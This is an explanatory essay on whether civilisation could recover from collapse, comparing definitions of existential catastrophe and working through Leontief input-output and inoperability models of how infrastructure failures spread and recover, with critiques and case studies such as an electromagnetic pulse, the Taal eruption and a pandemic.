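# Could civilisation recover? Interdependent-infrastructure models and the line between collapse and existential catastrophe

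## What counts as recovery, and how an economy's sectors depend on each other

Interdependent-infrastructure models describe mathematically how a failure in one sector of an economy, such as electricity, spreads to the sectors that rely on it, and how long repair takes. Economists and engineers use them mostly to study limited disasters such as blackouts and earthquakes, though some simulated the aftermath of nuclear attack during the Cold War. Many of these models have a return to normal built in and calculate only how long it takes, so their recovery times are not evidence that a worldwide loss of electricity, fuel and transport would be temporary.

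### Collapse and existential catastrophe

A global catastrophe is an event that seriously damages human life and production across the world, though researchers differ on how severe the damage must be. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) uses the death of 10% of the human population, more than 800 million people today, as a rough benchmark.

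A collapse is a large and lasting loss of the productive and organisational capacity that a society depends on. Joseph Tainter, a leading scholar of past collapses, emphasises political structure, defining collapse as a rapid and significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity (reported by Roman in *Theories and Models*). Both definitions leave open what happens afterwards. A collapse is recoverable if survivors can still restore enough capacity for a good long-term future, however long that takes.

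An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential (Bostrom 2013). *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the source of this definition, lists "unrecovered collapse" as one way for humanity to survive and still lose that potential. *The Precipice* (Ord 2020) defines the term as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and distinguishes extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. In an unrecoverable dystopia, civilisation stays intact in a terrible form and its infrastructure might still work well, so infrastructure models are useful mainly for studying collapse.

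### Depth, duration and permanence

People often confuse how much a society loses with how long it takes to recover and whether it ever does. A severe loss can be temporary. Bostrom's earlier *Existential Risks* (2002) calls a world war fought with conventional weapons extremely horrible, but classes it as "endurable" in the technical sense that humanity could eventually recover. Loss can also be permanent without any damage, as in Bostrom's case of "plateauing", where progress levels off for good, perhaps somewhat above today's level.

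In a thought experiment that Bostrom quotes, the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because extinction also removes all the history that could have followed. But that ranking depends on the surviving 1% being able to rebuild. If they cannot, the war that kills 99% also removes most of that future, so the loss is much closer to that of extinction.

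The length of a collapse is also a poor guide to whether it is permanent. Earth should stay habitable for about another billion years, and Bostrom calls a delay of several million years "brief" when the whole future is at stake. On that scale, a collapse lasting ten thousand years could still be recoverable, although hundreds of generations would live and die during it.

Nobody living through a collapse could observe that it was permanent. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, illustrates this with a totalitarian takeover of the world. If an existential catastrophe is an event that in fact destroys most of the value of humanity's future, then as long as the regime has some chance of falling soon, there is the same chance that the takeover was not an existential catastrophe. In another of Greaves's cases, the regime can never fall, but its subjects cannot know this and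 reasonably keep hoping. People living without electricity after a collapse would likewise be unable to know that recovery was impossible, and could reasonably keep hoping for it.

Greaves prefers to define existential catastrophe by expected value, the average value of the possible futures weighted by their probabilities. A dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown still counts under this definition. In practice, a collapse would count as "permanent" if reversal were very unlikely.

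Arepo (2022), in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, objects that treating recovery as a matter of probability removes the line between recoverable and unrecoverable. On this argument, every setback, even one as small as the 2008 financial crisis, carries some risk of a premature end, and on some assumptions the world's present prospects are already poor enough to count as unrecoverable. There is indeed no sharp line, but a collapse with a 95% chance of reversal is very different from one with a 5% chance, so an estimate of the probability of recovery after a catastrophe would be useful even without an agreed cut-off. A model can contribute to such an estimate only if permanent failure is one of its possible results.

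People can also disagree about who has the burden of proof. Bostrom suggests that one might expect civilisation to be rebuilt eventually even after a complete collapse, so anyone proposing a permanent collapse needs to explain why recovery would not occur. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) apply a similar standard to arguments about AI. They require separate explanations for the initial failure, its spread, the failure of safeguards and the loss of realistic ways to recover, and they hold that evidence for one step does not carry over to the rest. This standard seems right, but it should apply to optimists too. The claim that survivors would rebuild eventually is also about a sequence of events, and anyone making it needs to explain where the first working generator, its fuel and the people to run it would come from.

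### Recovery to what?

Suppose that ten years after its grid fails, a region feeds its remaining people with hand labour and draught animals but makes no steel. It has recovered if recovery means survival or food supply, but not if it means industrial output. Whether the region has kept its long-term potential depends on what later generations will be able to do, which we can't infer from its current food supply.

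Writers do not always say what they mean by "recovery". Arepo found the word used for the return of industry, for technology equivalent to today's, and for a space programme capable of settling other worlds. Maher and Baum (2013), in *Adaptation to and recovery from global catastrophe*, separate the outcomes in a sketch of human population over time, with different lines for extinction, survival in lower numbers, a return to the earlier state, and a return followed by expansion into space. Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, do not specify a measure for the vertical axis of their graphs, because the choice between total welfare, average welfare, inequality and other measures depends partly on ethics.

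"Back to where we were" is a vague target for recovery. Arepo cites Lewis Dartnell's picture of a rebuilt society in which traditional four-sail windmills generate electricity for local grids, a mixture of technologies that matches no date in the past. For Sienicki and Sienicki, recovery need not reproduce today's institutions or technologies, provided that people can preserve or restore enough capacity for a viable future. This standard is close to the sense of "recoverable" in the definition above. It differs from a return to last year's output because a poorer society might meet it, while a society that regained that output and then collapsed for good would not.

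Bostrom argues that collapse and recovery could repeat without end only under demanding conditions. The cause would have to be strong enough to bring down civilisation everywhere, too weak to kill everyone, and able to recur each time people rebuilt, whatever they had learned. The longer the period considered, the more likely the cycle is to end, either in lasting progress or in a collapse without recovery.

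If industrial output has not returned after fifty years, that shows only that recovery takes more than fifty years. To conclude that the collapse is permanent, one also needs a reason to think that recovery gets harder with time, for instance because machines rust and the people who could repair them die.

### Four kinds of interdependence

How hard it would be to reach any of these targets depends on what each sector needs from the others. Arnscheidt and colleagues complain that early work on global catastrophe often treated the risk as if it were just the hazard, the asteroid or the warming, and neglected how the world's connected systems would respond to it. Engineers who study infrastructure have a standard vocabulary for those connections. It comes from a 2001 paper by Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly, which Penn State World Campus excerpts at length in a course on health-care delivery.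 They separate a one-way dependency, in which one system relies on another, from an interdependency, in which each relies on the other, as Petit and Lewis (2015) set out in slides for a symposium on infrastructure. They then sort interdependencies into four classes, which can overlap:

- **Physical:** each system needs the material output of the other. A railway carries coal to a power station, and the power station supplies the railway.
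- **Cyber:** a system's state depends on information sent through the information infrastructure, such as the computerised control systems that run power grids and manage the movement of railcars.
- **Geographic:** a single local event can disturb several systems because they stand close together. If a power line and a fibre-optic cable hang under the same bridge, an explosion there can cut electricity, telecommunications and road traffic, although none of them affects the others in normal use.
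- **Logical:** the link runs through some other mechanism, often human decisions. Cheap petrol brings holidaymakers onto the roads, and congestion follows.

The class of a link affects repair as well as damage. Once a crew has rebuilt the bridge, it can restore the power line and the cable separately. The railway and the power station are harder to restore, since each needs the other's output while it is being repaired. Geographic links are also local, so they could bring down infrastructure across the world only if a great many local events happened at about the same time. Physical and cyber links can carry a failure over long distances from one starting point.

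Modellers can quantify such links in several ways. *Resilience of Critical Structures, Infrastructure, and Communities* (Cimellaro, Zamani Noori and colleagues, 2016) covers network, agent-based, system-dynamics and input-output models. Its case study, set in the 2011 Fukushima disaster, examines the electricity and water networks serving a nuclear power plant. Input-output analysis is the oldest of these approaches and the simplest to follow by hand.

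### The input-output table and the Leontief inverse

In the 1930s the economist Wassily Leontief began publishing tables of what each industry in the United States bought from every other. Such an input-output table has a row for each sector as a seller and a column for each sector as a buyer. A further column holds what goes to final users, meaning households and everyone else who takes the product for some purpose other than making the goods in the table. Here is the table for an invented economy with only two sectors, each producing 100 units a year:

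| Seller | To electricity | To fuel | To final users | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 10 | 40 | 50 | 100 |
| Fuel | 30 | 20 | 50 | 100 |

Dividing a purchase by the buyer's total output gives an input coefficient, the amount of one sector's product needed to make one unit of another's. One unit of electricity takes 0.1 of electricity and 0.3 of fuel. One unit of fuel takes 0.4 of electricity and 0.2 of fuel. With *E* and *F* for total output of electricity and fuel, the economy balances when

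```
E = 0.1 E + 0.4 F + 50
F = 0.3 E + 0.2 F + 50
```

and the solution is *E* = *F* = 100. Only half of what each sector makes ever reaches a final user. The other half goes into making more electricity and fuel.

For any number of sectors, economists write the same balance as *x* = *Ax* + *f*, where *x* is the list of total outputs, *f* the list of deliveries to final users, and *A* the grid of input coefficients. Rearranging gives *x* = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹*f*, where *I* is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. The grid (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ is the Leontief inverse. In the two-sector case it is short work:

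```
I − A = [  0.9  −0.4 ]      determinant = 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6
        [ −0.3   0.8 ]

(I − A)⁻¹ = (1 / 0.6) × [ 0.8  0.4 ]  =  [ 1.333  0.667 ]
                        [ 0.3  0.9 ]     [ 0.5    1.5   ]
```

Each column describes one extra unit delivered to final users, and each row the total output that the delivery requires from one sector:

| Output required | For one more unit of electricity delivered | For one more unit of fuel delivered |
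|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1.333 | 0.667 |
| Fuel | 0.5 | 1.5 |

So for a household to receive one more unit of electricity, power stations must generate 1.333 units, and the fuel sector must produce 0.5 units of fuel. For a motorist to receive one more unit of fuel, the fuel sector must produce 1.5 units, and power stations must generate 0.667 units of electricity.

These numbers are larger than the input coefficients because producing the inputs requires further inputs. The extra unit of electricity directly uses 0.1 of electricity and 0.3 of fuel. Making those takes another 0.13 of electricity and 0.09 of fuel, and making those in turn takes 0.049 and 0.057. The amounts soon shrink by about half each round, and adding them all to the original unit gives 1.333 of electricity and 0.5 of fuel. Only 0.3 of that fuel is used directly, so counting only the power station's fuel bill for the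 extra unit would miss two fifths of the total.

The table represents physical interdependence well. It represents cyber interdependence only as far as sectors buy information services from each other, and it leaves out the shared bridge. It also assumes that inputs are used in fixed proportions, so that a unit of electricity always takes 0.3 units of fuel, and that output follows demand, as if plant and workers were always available. Because the equations can't represent damage such as a power station burning down, modellers add a measure called inoperability, the share of a sector's normal output that is missing.

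If final users take 40 units of electricity instead of 50, electricity output falls by 13.3 units, to 86.7, and fuel output falls by 5, to 95. When final users take 50 units again, both outputs return to 100, whether the interruption lasted a week or a century, because the equations don't account for time, physical decay or lost skills. Restoring the old deliveries while keeping the old coefficients therefore assumes that the old economy still exists to produce them.

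## Inoperability: estimating how a failure spreads between sectors

The inoperability input-output model estimates how much output every sector of an economy loses when something disturbs one or more of them. It rewrites Leontief's input-output balance in terms of losses as shares of normal output, so 0 means a sector is working as planned and 1 means it has stopped. Its developers, at the University of Virginia, applied it to terrorism, bridge closures and nuclear attack. In *Negative IO Supply Shock Analyses*, Oosterhaven (2022) calls it one of the most used approaches to supply failures but argues that it is badly suited to them.

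### Two versions of one equation

Haimes and Jiang (2001), in *Leontief-Based Model of Risk in Complex Interconnected Infrastructures*, set out to describe the connections within and between infrastructures. Their coefficients measured physical dependence. For each pair of systems, someone had to judge how much of its function one would lose if the other failed. If a water utility could pump only a fifth of its normal supply without the grid, its dependence on electricity would be 0.8.

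No statistical office collects such numbers. Panzieri, Oliva and Setola (2011) note in *Fuzzy Consensus and Synchronization* that modellers often get them from the people who run the systems, who may describe an outage only in words such as "severe". Oosterhaven (2017) reports in *On the limited usability of the inoperability IO model* that the physical version of the inoperability model proved very hard to estimate.

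In 2004 Joost Santos and Haimes replaced the judgements with economic data. *Inoperability Input-Output Model for Interdependent Infrastructure Sectors. I* (Haimes, Horowitz and colleagues, 2005) sets out the theory. The data come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the US agency that compiles the national accounts. Its most detailed tables record what nearly 500 industries buy from each other. It updates these tables every five years and a coarser 60-sector version every year (Haimes, 2006, *Risk Assessment and Management for National Interdependent Infrastructure and Economic Systems*).

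The equation stayed the same, but the meaning of its coefficients changed. The engineer's 0.8 is the share of its function that a water utility loses without electricity. Coefficients from national accounts measure spending, and a hospital might spend 1% of its budget on electricity and still be unable to operate without it. The direction of dependence also changed, as the derivation shows.

### Deriving the equation

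Let *x* be planned output and *f* planned deliveries to final users, and let *x′* and *f′* be the same quantities after a disturbance. Both situations satisfy Leontief's balance, so *x* = *Ax* + *f* and *x′* = *Ax′* + *f′*. Subtracting the second from the first gives the losses:

```
x − x′ = A(x − x′) + (f − f′)
```

Dividing each row by the planned output of that row's sector turns the losses into shares:

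```
q = A*q + c*        with solution        q = (I − A*)⁻¹ c*

q_i   = (x_i − x′_i) / x_i      inoperability of sector i
c*_i  = (f_i − f′_i) / x_i      lost final demand, as a share of planned output
a*_ij = a_ij x_j / x_i          share of sector i's output that sector j buys
```

The disturbance *c\** is the fall in purchases by final users divided by the sector's whole planned output. If households normally take half of all electricity and stop buying it altogether, *c\** for electricity is 0.5, which is the highest it can be.

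The entries of *A\** follow from *a_ij x_j*, the amount sector *j* buys from sector *i*. In the two-sector economy of electricity and fuel, both sectors produce 100 units, so *A\** contains the same numbers as *A*. Electricity sells 10% of its output to itself and 40% to fuel, while fuel sells 30% to electricity and 20% to itself. If the fuel sector produced 200 units and still sold 30 to electricity, the input coefficient would remain 0.3, but the entry in *A\** would fall to 0.15, because electricity would be buying a smaller share of fuel's output.

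Crowther, Dicdican and colleagues (2004), in *Assessing and Managing Risk of Terrorism to Virginia's Interdependent Transportation Systems*, describe each row of *A\** as the extra inoperability that other industries contribute to the industry on that row. When the coefficients come from the accounts, this extra inoperability reflects those other industries buying less. A diagram in Haimes's slides shows coal affecting the inoperability of electric power. The coefficient measures how much electricity the coal mines buy, though a reader would naturally take the diagram to mean that power stations run out of coal.

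### A fall in demand, round by round

Suppose final users stop buying 30 of their usual 50 units of electricity and go on buying fuel as before. Then *c\** = (0.30, 0), and the inverse from the two-sector example gives

```
q (electricity) = 1.333 × 0.30 = 0.40
q (fuel)        = 0.5   × 0.30 = 0.15
```

Electricity output falls to 60 units and fuel output to 85. Multiplying the disturbance by *A\** again and again shows how the losses build up:

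| Round | Electricity | Fuel |
|---|---|---|
| Final users buy less | 0.300 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.030 | 0.090 |
| 2 | 0.039 | 0.027 |
| 3 | 0.015 | 0.017 |
| 4 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| All later rounds | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Total | 0.400 | 0.150 |

In the first round, power stations generating 30 fewer units need 9 fewer units of fuel and 3 fewer of their own electricity. In the second, the fuel sector sells 9 fewer units, so it needs 3.6 fewer units of electricity and 1.8 fewer of its own fuel. The power stations' 3-unit cut has similar effects, and the rounds continue until the further reductions are negligible.

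No sector in this example faces a shortage. The fuel sector now needs 34 units of electricity and receives 34. Its output falls because power stations buy 18 units of fuel instead of 30, and because it needs 3 fewer units of fuel itself. The loss has spread backwards, from a customer to its supplier. In a blackout, the main damage spreads forwards, from supplier to customer, as when a refinery has plenty of orders but no power for its pumps. Modelling how a shortage spreads forwards requires different equations.

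Tracing losses backwards, from customers to suppliers, is appropriate for some events. Haimes's team modelled a week-long terrorism alert that closed businesses and kept customers away, and found that closing restaurants and bars would cause significant losses to fishing and forestry. They estimated that such an alert would cost $209 billion if it covered the whole United States and $6.3 billion if it covered only the Newark area. Oosterhaven agrees that the model suits cases where frightened people stop flying or booking hotels, provided the analyst also counts what they buy instead.

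As in Leontief's model, output returns to normal once final users resume their old purchases, because *c\** is then zero and the only solution is *q* = 0. The results can show a permanent loss only if the analyst enters a permanent disturbance.

Leontief's model could already produce these results. Multiplying the 30 lost units by the first column of the Leontief inverse gives output losses of 40 and 15, and dividing these by 100 gives the inoperabilities. In *Reflections on the Inoperability Input–Output Model*, Dietzenbacher and Miller (2015) therefore call the inoperability model a straightforward but potentially very relevant application of Leontief's. This description is correct for the version built on national accounts.

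The change of units makes sectors of different sizes easier to compare. In an example from Crowther and colleagues, a sector that loses $1 million out of a planned $5 million has an inoperability of 20%, while one that loses $10 million out of $1 billion has an inoperability of 1%. The second sector ranks higher by money lost but lower by inoperability. Neither ranking adds any information about dependence to what was in the original table.

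### An electromagnetic pulse over the north-eastern United States

The developers' best-known case study concerns a nuclear weapon exploded high above the ground. The blast would produce an intense electromagnetic pulse, which can disrupt or destroy electronic equipment over a wide area. A US national commission on such attacks had the Virginia group estimate the economic effects, and Haimes's slides describe the study's design and some of its results.

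The region was a circle with a radius of 584 miles centred on eastern Pennsylvania. The analysts entered losses in two groups of sectors, electric power and the makers of equipment vulnerable to the pulse, and calculated the effect on nearly 500 sectors. In the power outage results, coal mining had the highest inoperability, losing 6.8% of its planned production. Railways, kitchenware and plastics also ranked near the top. The workforce had the largest financial loss, at about $11.9 billion, followed by coal at about $1.8 billion.

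Coal ranks where one would expect in a model that passes losses back to suppliers, since coal mines sell to power stations and railways carry the coal. Hospitals and waterworks would be in serious trouble without electricity, but they are not major suppliers to power stations or railways. The ranking is a reasonable list of the industries that would lose business if power stations generated less, but a much poorer guide to which services would stop first in a blackout.

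Haimes also presented a trade-off between the two groups, in which restoring 2.1% of power operation would reduce the annual loss by $65 billion, the same as restoring 9% of the vulnerable equipment sectors. Because the equations are linear, each further 2.1% of power restored reduces the loss by the same $65 billion, including the last 2.1% that keeps a city's water pumps running. In a separate comparison using a dynamic version of the model, restoring power in 30 days instead of 60 would save $12 billion, but the analysts supplied both recovery times.

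According to the slides, all the case studies concern large financial effects "as opposed to life or death", so whether a civilisation would survive is well outside the questions the developers were trying to answer.

### Entering a power failure as a fall in demand

An electromagnetic pulse destroys equipment, but the model accepts only changes in what final users buy. Crowther and colleagues therefore treat lost supply as lost demand, arguing that a cut in supply necessarily reduces demand because people cannot consume what is not there. Barker and Santos, in *Measuring the Efficacy of Inventory with a Dynamic Input-Output Model*, likewise allow *c\** to include reductions in demand caused by reduced supply as well as those caused by consumers' fear.

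Consumption has to fall when supply does, but it is hard to decide whose consumption falls and by how much. Suppose a storm destroys half the power stations in the two-sector economy, so that electricity output cannot exceed 50. To reproduce this, the analyst has to find the fall in final demand that brings output down to 50, which is 0.5 / 1.333 = 0.375 of normal output. Final users give up 37.5 of their 50 units, and fuel output falls by about 19%. The fuel sector still receives all the electricity it orders, while households are left with a quarter of their normal supply. Perhaps a government would ration electricity that way, but here the allocation is an artefact of the method.

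An analyst who skips this conversion and enters 0.5 as *c\** gets an inoperability of 0.67 for electricity, although only half the power stations are gone. The 50 lost units already include electricity that other industries would have bought, so the model counts the drop in industrial purchases twice. Oosterhaven (2017) finds this double counting in published applications and illustrates it with an economy in which each unit of final demand requires two units of output on average. The two-sector economy has the same average. Entering 0.5 for both sectors, to represent the loss of half of all capacity, gives an inoperability of 1 for each. Entering 1 for both gives 2, which would mean that each sector loses twice its original output.

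Even a careful conversion sometimes fails. Mining sells almost nothing to final users, so, as Oosterhaven points out, removing all final demand for its products would still not reproduce a sizeable loss of mining output. A total blackout in the two-sector economy raises the same problem. If final users keep buying fuel as usual, they would have to cut their electricity purchases by 75 units to bring electricity output to zero, but they only buy 50. Output reaches zero in the model only if they stop buying fuel too, and then the whole economy has stopped for lack of customers. The equations therefore have no solution that represents the start of a global catastrophic infrastructure loss, the failure of electricity and the industry that depends on it across much of the world, because people would still want fuel as badly as ever.

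Dietzenbacher and Miller suggest an alternative called hypothetical extraction, which deletes a sector from the table and recalculates the output of the remaining sectors. Deleting electricity from the two-sector economy leaves *F* = 0.2*F* + 50, so fuel output falls from 100 to 62.5. Oosterhaven objects that extraction captures only the loss of the deleted sector's demand, and the example shows this, because refineries still produce 62.5 units of fuel with no electricity.

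Some modellers have instead used a supply-driven form of the input-output model, in which losses pass forward from suppliers to users. In the slides *On Math versus Econ in Input-Output Models*, Oosterhaven (2025) rejects this form because it treats all inputs as interchangeable, which would allow factories to make new cars without engines. Oosterhaven considers the ordinary demand-driven model's assumption of unlimited supply acceptable at the bottom of a business cycle, when machines and workers are idle for lack of orders. That assumption does not hold after a catastrophe, when the machines needed to fill orders are missing.

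### Are the rankings still useful?

The model's developers defend it as practical. Haimes, Santos and colleagues (2008), in *Risk Analysis in Interdependent Infrastructures*, call it an "inexpensive, holistic method", but admit that it averages over places and gives no details of recovery over time. Barker and Santos concede that it may miss some of the complexity of infrastructure, but think that its ease of interpretation and the large amount of official data outweigh this. A physical model of 500 industries would cost far more to build and might never be finished. A state transport department with a modest budget can instead use existing tables to list vulnerable sectors, then investigate them by other means.

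There is some evidence that the totals are realistic. Crowther and colleagues report that the model's estimate of the cost of the August 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States came within 4% of a figure published by the Anderson Economic Group, a consultancy. However, the modellers took their data on the extent of the outage from that same group, so the two estimates were not independent. Agreement on the total also cannot confirm the model's breakdown by sector, which is what a ranking depends on.

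Oosterhaven, whose first version of the critique was titled *On the doubtful usability of the inoperability IO model* (2015), thinks the rankings will almost certainly be wrong and lead to bad policy advice. One reason is that several applications apply the same percentage disturbance to every industry, which does not make the comparison fair. Public transport sells mostly to the public, so halving final demand for it does far more damage to other sectors than halving final demand for mining products. Mining then looks unimportant because few households buy ore.

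The other reason is that the model leaves out so much. It omits the losses of firms that cannot get an essential input. These losses may be many times larger than the original loss. It also omits gains, such as when firms elsewhere replace the lost production. For an ordinary regional disaster, it is hard to say in advance which omission is larger. In a worldwide collapse, there would be few undamaged firms elsewhere, so the omitted gains would shrink while the omitted losses grew. The model would then be more likely to understate the damage, despite its tendency to double-count.

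So the defence works for falls in demand, and perhaps for drawing up a first list of industries to examine after a small supply failure, but not for choosing which sectors to protect so that a society could restart after losing its grid. Haimes himself limits the model to changes that are small compared with the overall economy, and to cases where substitution is unimportant or the analyst has worked out its effects separately.

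## Recovery time: what the dynamic model calculates and what it assumes

The static inoperability model does not show how long losses last. Lian and Haimes (2006), in *Managing the risk of terrorism to interdependent infrastructure systems*, added time. Their dynamic inoperability input-output model starts from the damage on the first day and traces each sector's inoperability as it recovers. They demonstrated it on a two-sector economy, then on a terrorist attack scenario covering 59 sectors in Virginia. The equation is

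```
dq/dt = K [ A*q + c* − q ]
```

where *q*, *A\** and *c\** mean what they did in the static model, *dq/dt* is the change in inoperability per day, and *K* holds one recovery rate, *k*, for each sector. For electricity in the two-sector economy of electricity and fuel, this becomes

```
dq_E/dt = k_E [ 0.1 q_E + 0.4 q_F + c*_E − q_E ]
```

Together, the first three terms in the bracket give the inoperability that lower purchases by industry and final users would account for. If electricity's actual inoperability is above that level, the inoperability falls, and *k* sets how much of the gap closes each day.

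### What drives the recovery

The same rule, written for output instead of losses, is *dx/dt* = *K*[*Ax* + *f* − *x*]. Here *Ax* + *f* is everything ordered and *x* is everything produced, so a sector raises its output whenever orders exceed it. In the model, unfilled orders alone therefore restore a burnt-out power station, without using any steel or cement.

Leontief's own dynamic model does include the capital needed for growth. In *x* = *Ax* + *f* + *B dx/dt*, *B* represents the machines and buildings a sector needs to expand. In *Exploring Dynamic Inoperability Input-Output Modelling of Cascading Consequences in a Total Defence Perspective*, a note for Norway's defence research establishment, Sellevåg (2021) derives the inoperability version by setting *K* = −*B*⁻¹ and interprets *B* as willingness to invest in a faster recovery. Because of the minus sign, a positive recovery rate corresponds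 to a negative capital requirement.

### Setting the recovery rate

Suppose that one sector is damaged, the others are working normally and the disturbance is over. If effects that come back through other sectors are ignored, the equation reduces to *dq/dt* = −*k*(1 − *a\**)*q*, where *a\** is the share of its own output that the sector uses itself. Inoperability then falls by the same proportion every day. Solving for *k* gives

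```
k = ln( q(0) / q(T) ) / ( T (1 − a*) )
```

The analyst has to supply *T*, the number of days inoperability takes to fall from *q*(0) to some low level *q*(*T*). Sellevåg suggests asking experts how long a sector would take to get from complete failure to 5% inoperability. The analyst needs a cut-off because exponential decay never reaches zero, and the choice affects *k*. When *a\** is small, thirty days to reach 5% gives a *k* of about 0.10, while thirty days to reach 1% gives about 0.15.

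Take an electricity sector at 40% inoperability that experts expect to reach 1% in 60 days, with *a\** = 0.1:

```
k = ln(0.40 / 0.01) / (60 × 0.9) = 3.689 / 54 = 0.068 a day
```

With this *k*, the single-sector solution reproduces the 60-day recovery from 40% inoperability to 1%. If the initial damage doubles to 80% and *k* stays the same, recovery to 1% takes 71 days, 11 more than before. Recovery from complete failure takes 75. The model uses the same *k* at 100% inoperability as at 40%, although a utility that had lost everything would also have lost the power for its own workshops. Making repair depend on surviving capacity requires different equations.

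### The losses and delays that follow

The model calculates more once several sectors interact. Suppose fuel is undamaged at first, and the analyst expects that it would recover twice as fast as electricity, from 40% to 1% inoperability in 30 days. With *a\** = 0.2, its *k* is 0.154.

| Day | Electricity, by the single-sector formula | Electricity, with fuel included | Fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 0% |
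| 10 | 21.6% | 22.8% | 7.6% |
| 30 | 6.3% | 8.6% | 4.7% |
| 60 | 1.0% | 2.2% | 1.3% |
| 90 | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Electricity's inoperability now takes 77 days to fall to 1% instead of 60, and fuel's peaks at 7.7% on day 12. If the coefficients come from national accounts, the extra 17 days reflect lower electricity purchases by fuel companies rather than a shortage of fuel at power stations.

Adding up the daily losses gives (*I* − *A\**)⁻¹*K*⁻¹*q*(0), which is 7.8 days of normal electricity output and 2.9 days of normal fuel output. Since *k* is inversely proportional to *T*, both losses double if the analyst expects electricity to take 120 days to recover instead of 60. An estimate of the losses that a faster repair would avoid is therefore no more reliable than the recovery times used to calculate it.

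The timing results can still be useful to planners. Sellevåg modelled twelve-hour outages in an invented country with thirteen sectors, each with a seven-day recovery time. Sectors affected only indirectly reached their worst point 40 to 80 hours after the outage began, long after it had ended. Cutting electricity's recovery time to five days reduced the total disruption, but making the same cut for air transport as well added little. A ministry choosing between two repair budgets could use that result if it trusted the model's coefficients.

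### Why inoperability always falls to zero

Once the disturbance is over, *c\** is zero. Suppose first that every sector sells at least some of its output to final users. Recovery then follows in four steps:

1. Each row of *A\** lists the shares of one sector's output that industries buy. Final users take the rest, so the row adds up to some number *r* below 1. In the two-sector economy, *r* is 0.5 for both sectors.
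2. At any moment, pick the sector with the highest inoperability and call that level *q*max. No sector is worse off, so the inoperability passed to it by all sectors together, its entry in *A\*q*, is at most *r* × *q*max.
3. The bracket in the equation is therefore at most (*r* − 1)*q*max, which is negative. As *k* is positive, this sector's inoperability is falling, by at least *k*(1 − *r*)*q*max a day.
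4. The same holds for whichever sector is worst off next. The highest inoperability in the economy therefore keeps shrinking by at least a fixed proportion per day, and every other sector's is at or below it, so all of them approach zero.

Some sectors, such as mining, sell almost nothing to final users, so their *r* can be 1. The proof still works if the undamaged economy was productive, meaning that it could make more of every product than production used up, but it requires dividing each sector's inoperability by a weight before comparing sectors. The weights *v* = (*I* − *A\**)⁻¹**1**, where **1** is a list of ones, work because *A\*v* = *v* − **1**, which is smaller than *v* in every row.

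The proof holds however bad the damage was. Suppose that both sectors stop completely, so that there is no fuel to generate electricity and no electricity to refine fuel. Final users still order 50 units of each, and the equation raises output in response to orders. Electricity output starts rising from zero by 3.4% of normal output a day, and both sectors are back to at least 99% of normal after 104 days.

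Recovery is built into these equations, so no study that uses them can show that recovery would happen. Some Cold War models of nuclear attack also had it built in. As in the static model, a loss is permanent only if the analyst makes it so, here by keeping *c\** above zero forever or by setting a damaged sector's *k* to zero. Building in recovery does little harm in studies of blackouts and storms, because everyone already expects the power to come back and only wants to know how much the wait will cost.

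### A volcano and a pandemic

Taal, a volcano south of Manila, erupted on 12 January 2020 and covered nearby provinces in ash. Researchers used the dynamic model to estimate the losses in 14 sectors of the regional economy, taking the damage and recovery times from the Philippine disaster agency's situation report:

| System | Initial inoperability | Average recovery time |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 19.5% | 6 days |
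| Water | 0.9% | about 13 days |
| Land transport | 3% | 15 days |

The estimated loss was 2.8 billion pesos. Manufacturing lost 1.14 billion and trade 0.53 billion, although the researchers had entered no direct damage to either. With the same initial damage but longer recovery times, the total rose to 3.5 billion. The government's figure was 4.8 billion, but it included direct damage to farming, forestry and fishing, which the researchers had left out. The comparison partly supports the size of the estimate, but it doesn't test whether the model can predict recovery, since the recovery times came from the official record.

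The eruption closed nine road sections, and six had reopened by 30 January. The researchers averaged the closure times of those six to get the recovery time for roads. They left out the other three because these were still closed when the agency published its report. This probably made little difference to the estimate for Taal. But recovery times drawn from past disasters come from systems that did recover, and after a much larger disaster the cases left out could account for most of the damage.

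Orsi and Santos (2009), in *Estimating Workforce-Related Economic Impact of a Pandemic on the Commonwealth of Virginia*, modelled a disaster that keeps workers at home but leaves buildings and machines intact. They ran 10,000 simulations of a four-week pandemic in which 15% of people fall ill. The average loss was $4.6 billion, or 1.3% of the state's GDP. Every sector's inoperability had fallen to 1% of its peak by day 91, 63 days after the pandemic ended. When 25% of people fell ill, the loss rose to $7.7 billion, but the inoperability curves kept the same shape. If recovery is defined relative to the peak, a linear model gives much the same recovery time for mild and severe pandemics of equal length.

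Recovery starts abruptly on day 28, when the absence figures the modellers entered drop to zero. Orsi and Santos write that the model then recovers "as though every person returned to work". This is a close enough approximation for a pandemic that kills few people of working age. *Epidemiological and economic impact of COVID-19 in the US* (2021) uses the same model and includes deaths in the loss of labour, along with illness and stay-at-home orders. If a pandemic killed many of the engineers who run a grid, modellers would have to supply the time needed to train replacements as an input, as they do with any other recovery time.

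### Stocks and setbacks

Much of the later work is meant to keep the model from overstating losses. Jonkeren and Giannopoulos (2014), in *Analysing Critical Infrastructure Failure with a Resilience Inoperability Input-Output Model*, argue that modellers will overestimate the damage if they leave out the ways firms cope with a disruption, such as selling from stock.

Barker and Santos separate a sector's ability to produce from its ability to deliver, so a factory with a full warehouse can keep supplying customers while it is shut. In one of their two-sector examples, a sector that normally makes $2 million of goods a day loses 15% of its production. Without stocks, the two sectors together lose $2.15 million over 30 days. If the damaged sector starts with $400,000 of finished goods, enough to cover a little over a day of the shortfall, the loss falls to $1.64 million.

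Stocks delay and reduce the losses but have no effect on repair, even when they run out. Production capacity recovers along an exponential path set by a repair time that the analyst enters, and the formula for that path leaves out any dependence on other sectors. Barker and Santos allow analysts to substitute another path where they know that a sector recovers differently. The method could therefore represent a factory that never reopens, but only if the analyst assumed that outcome in advance.

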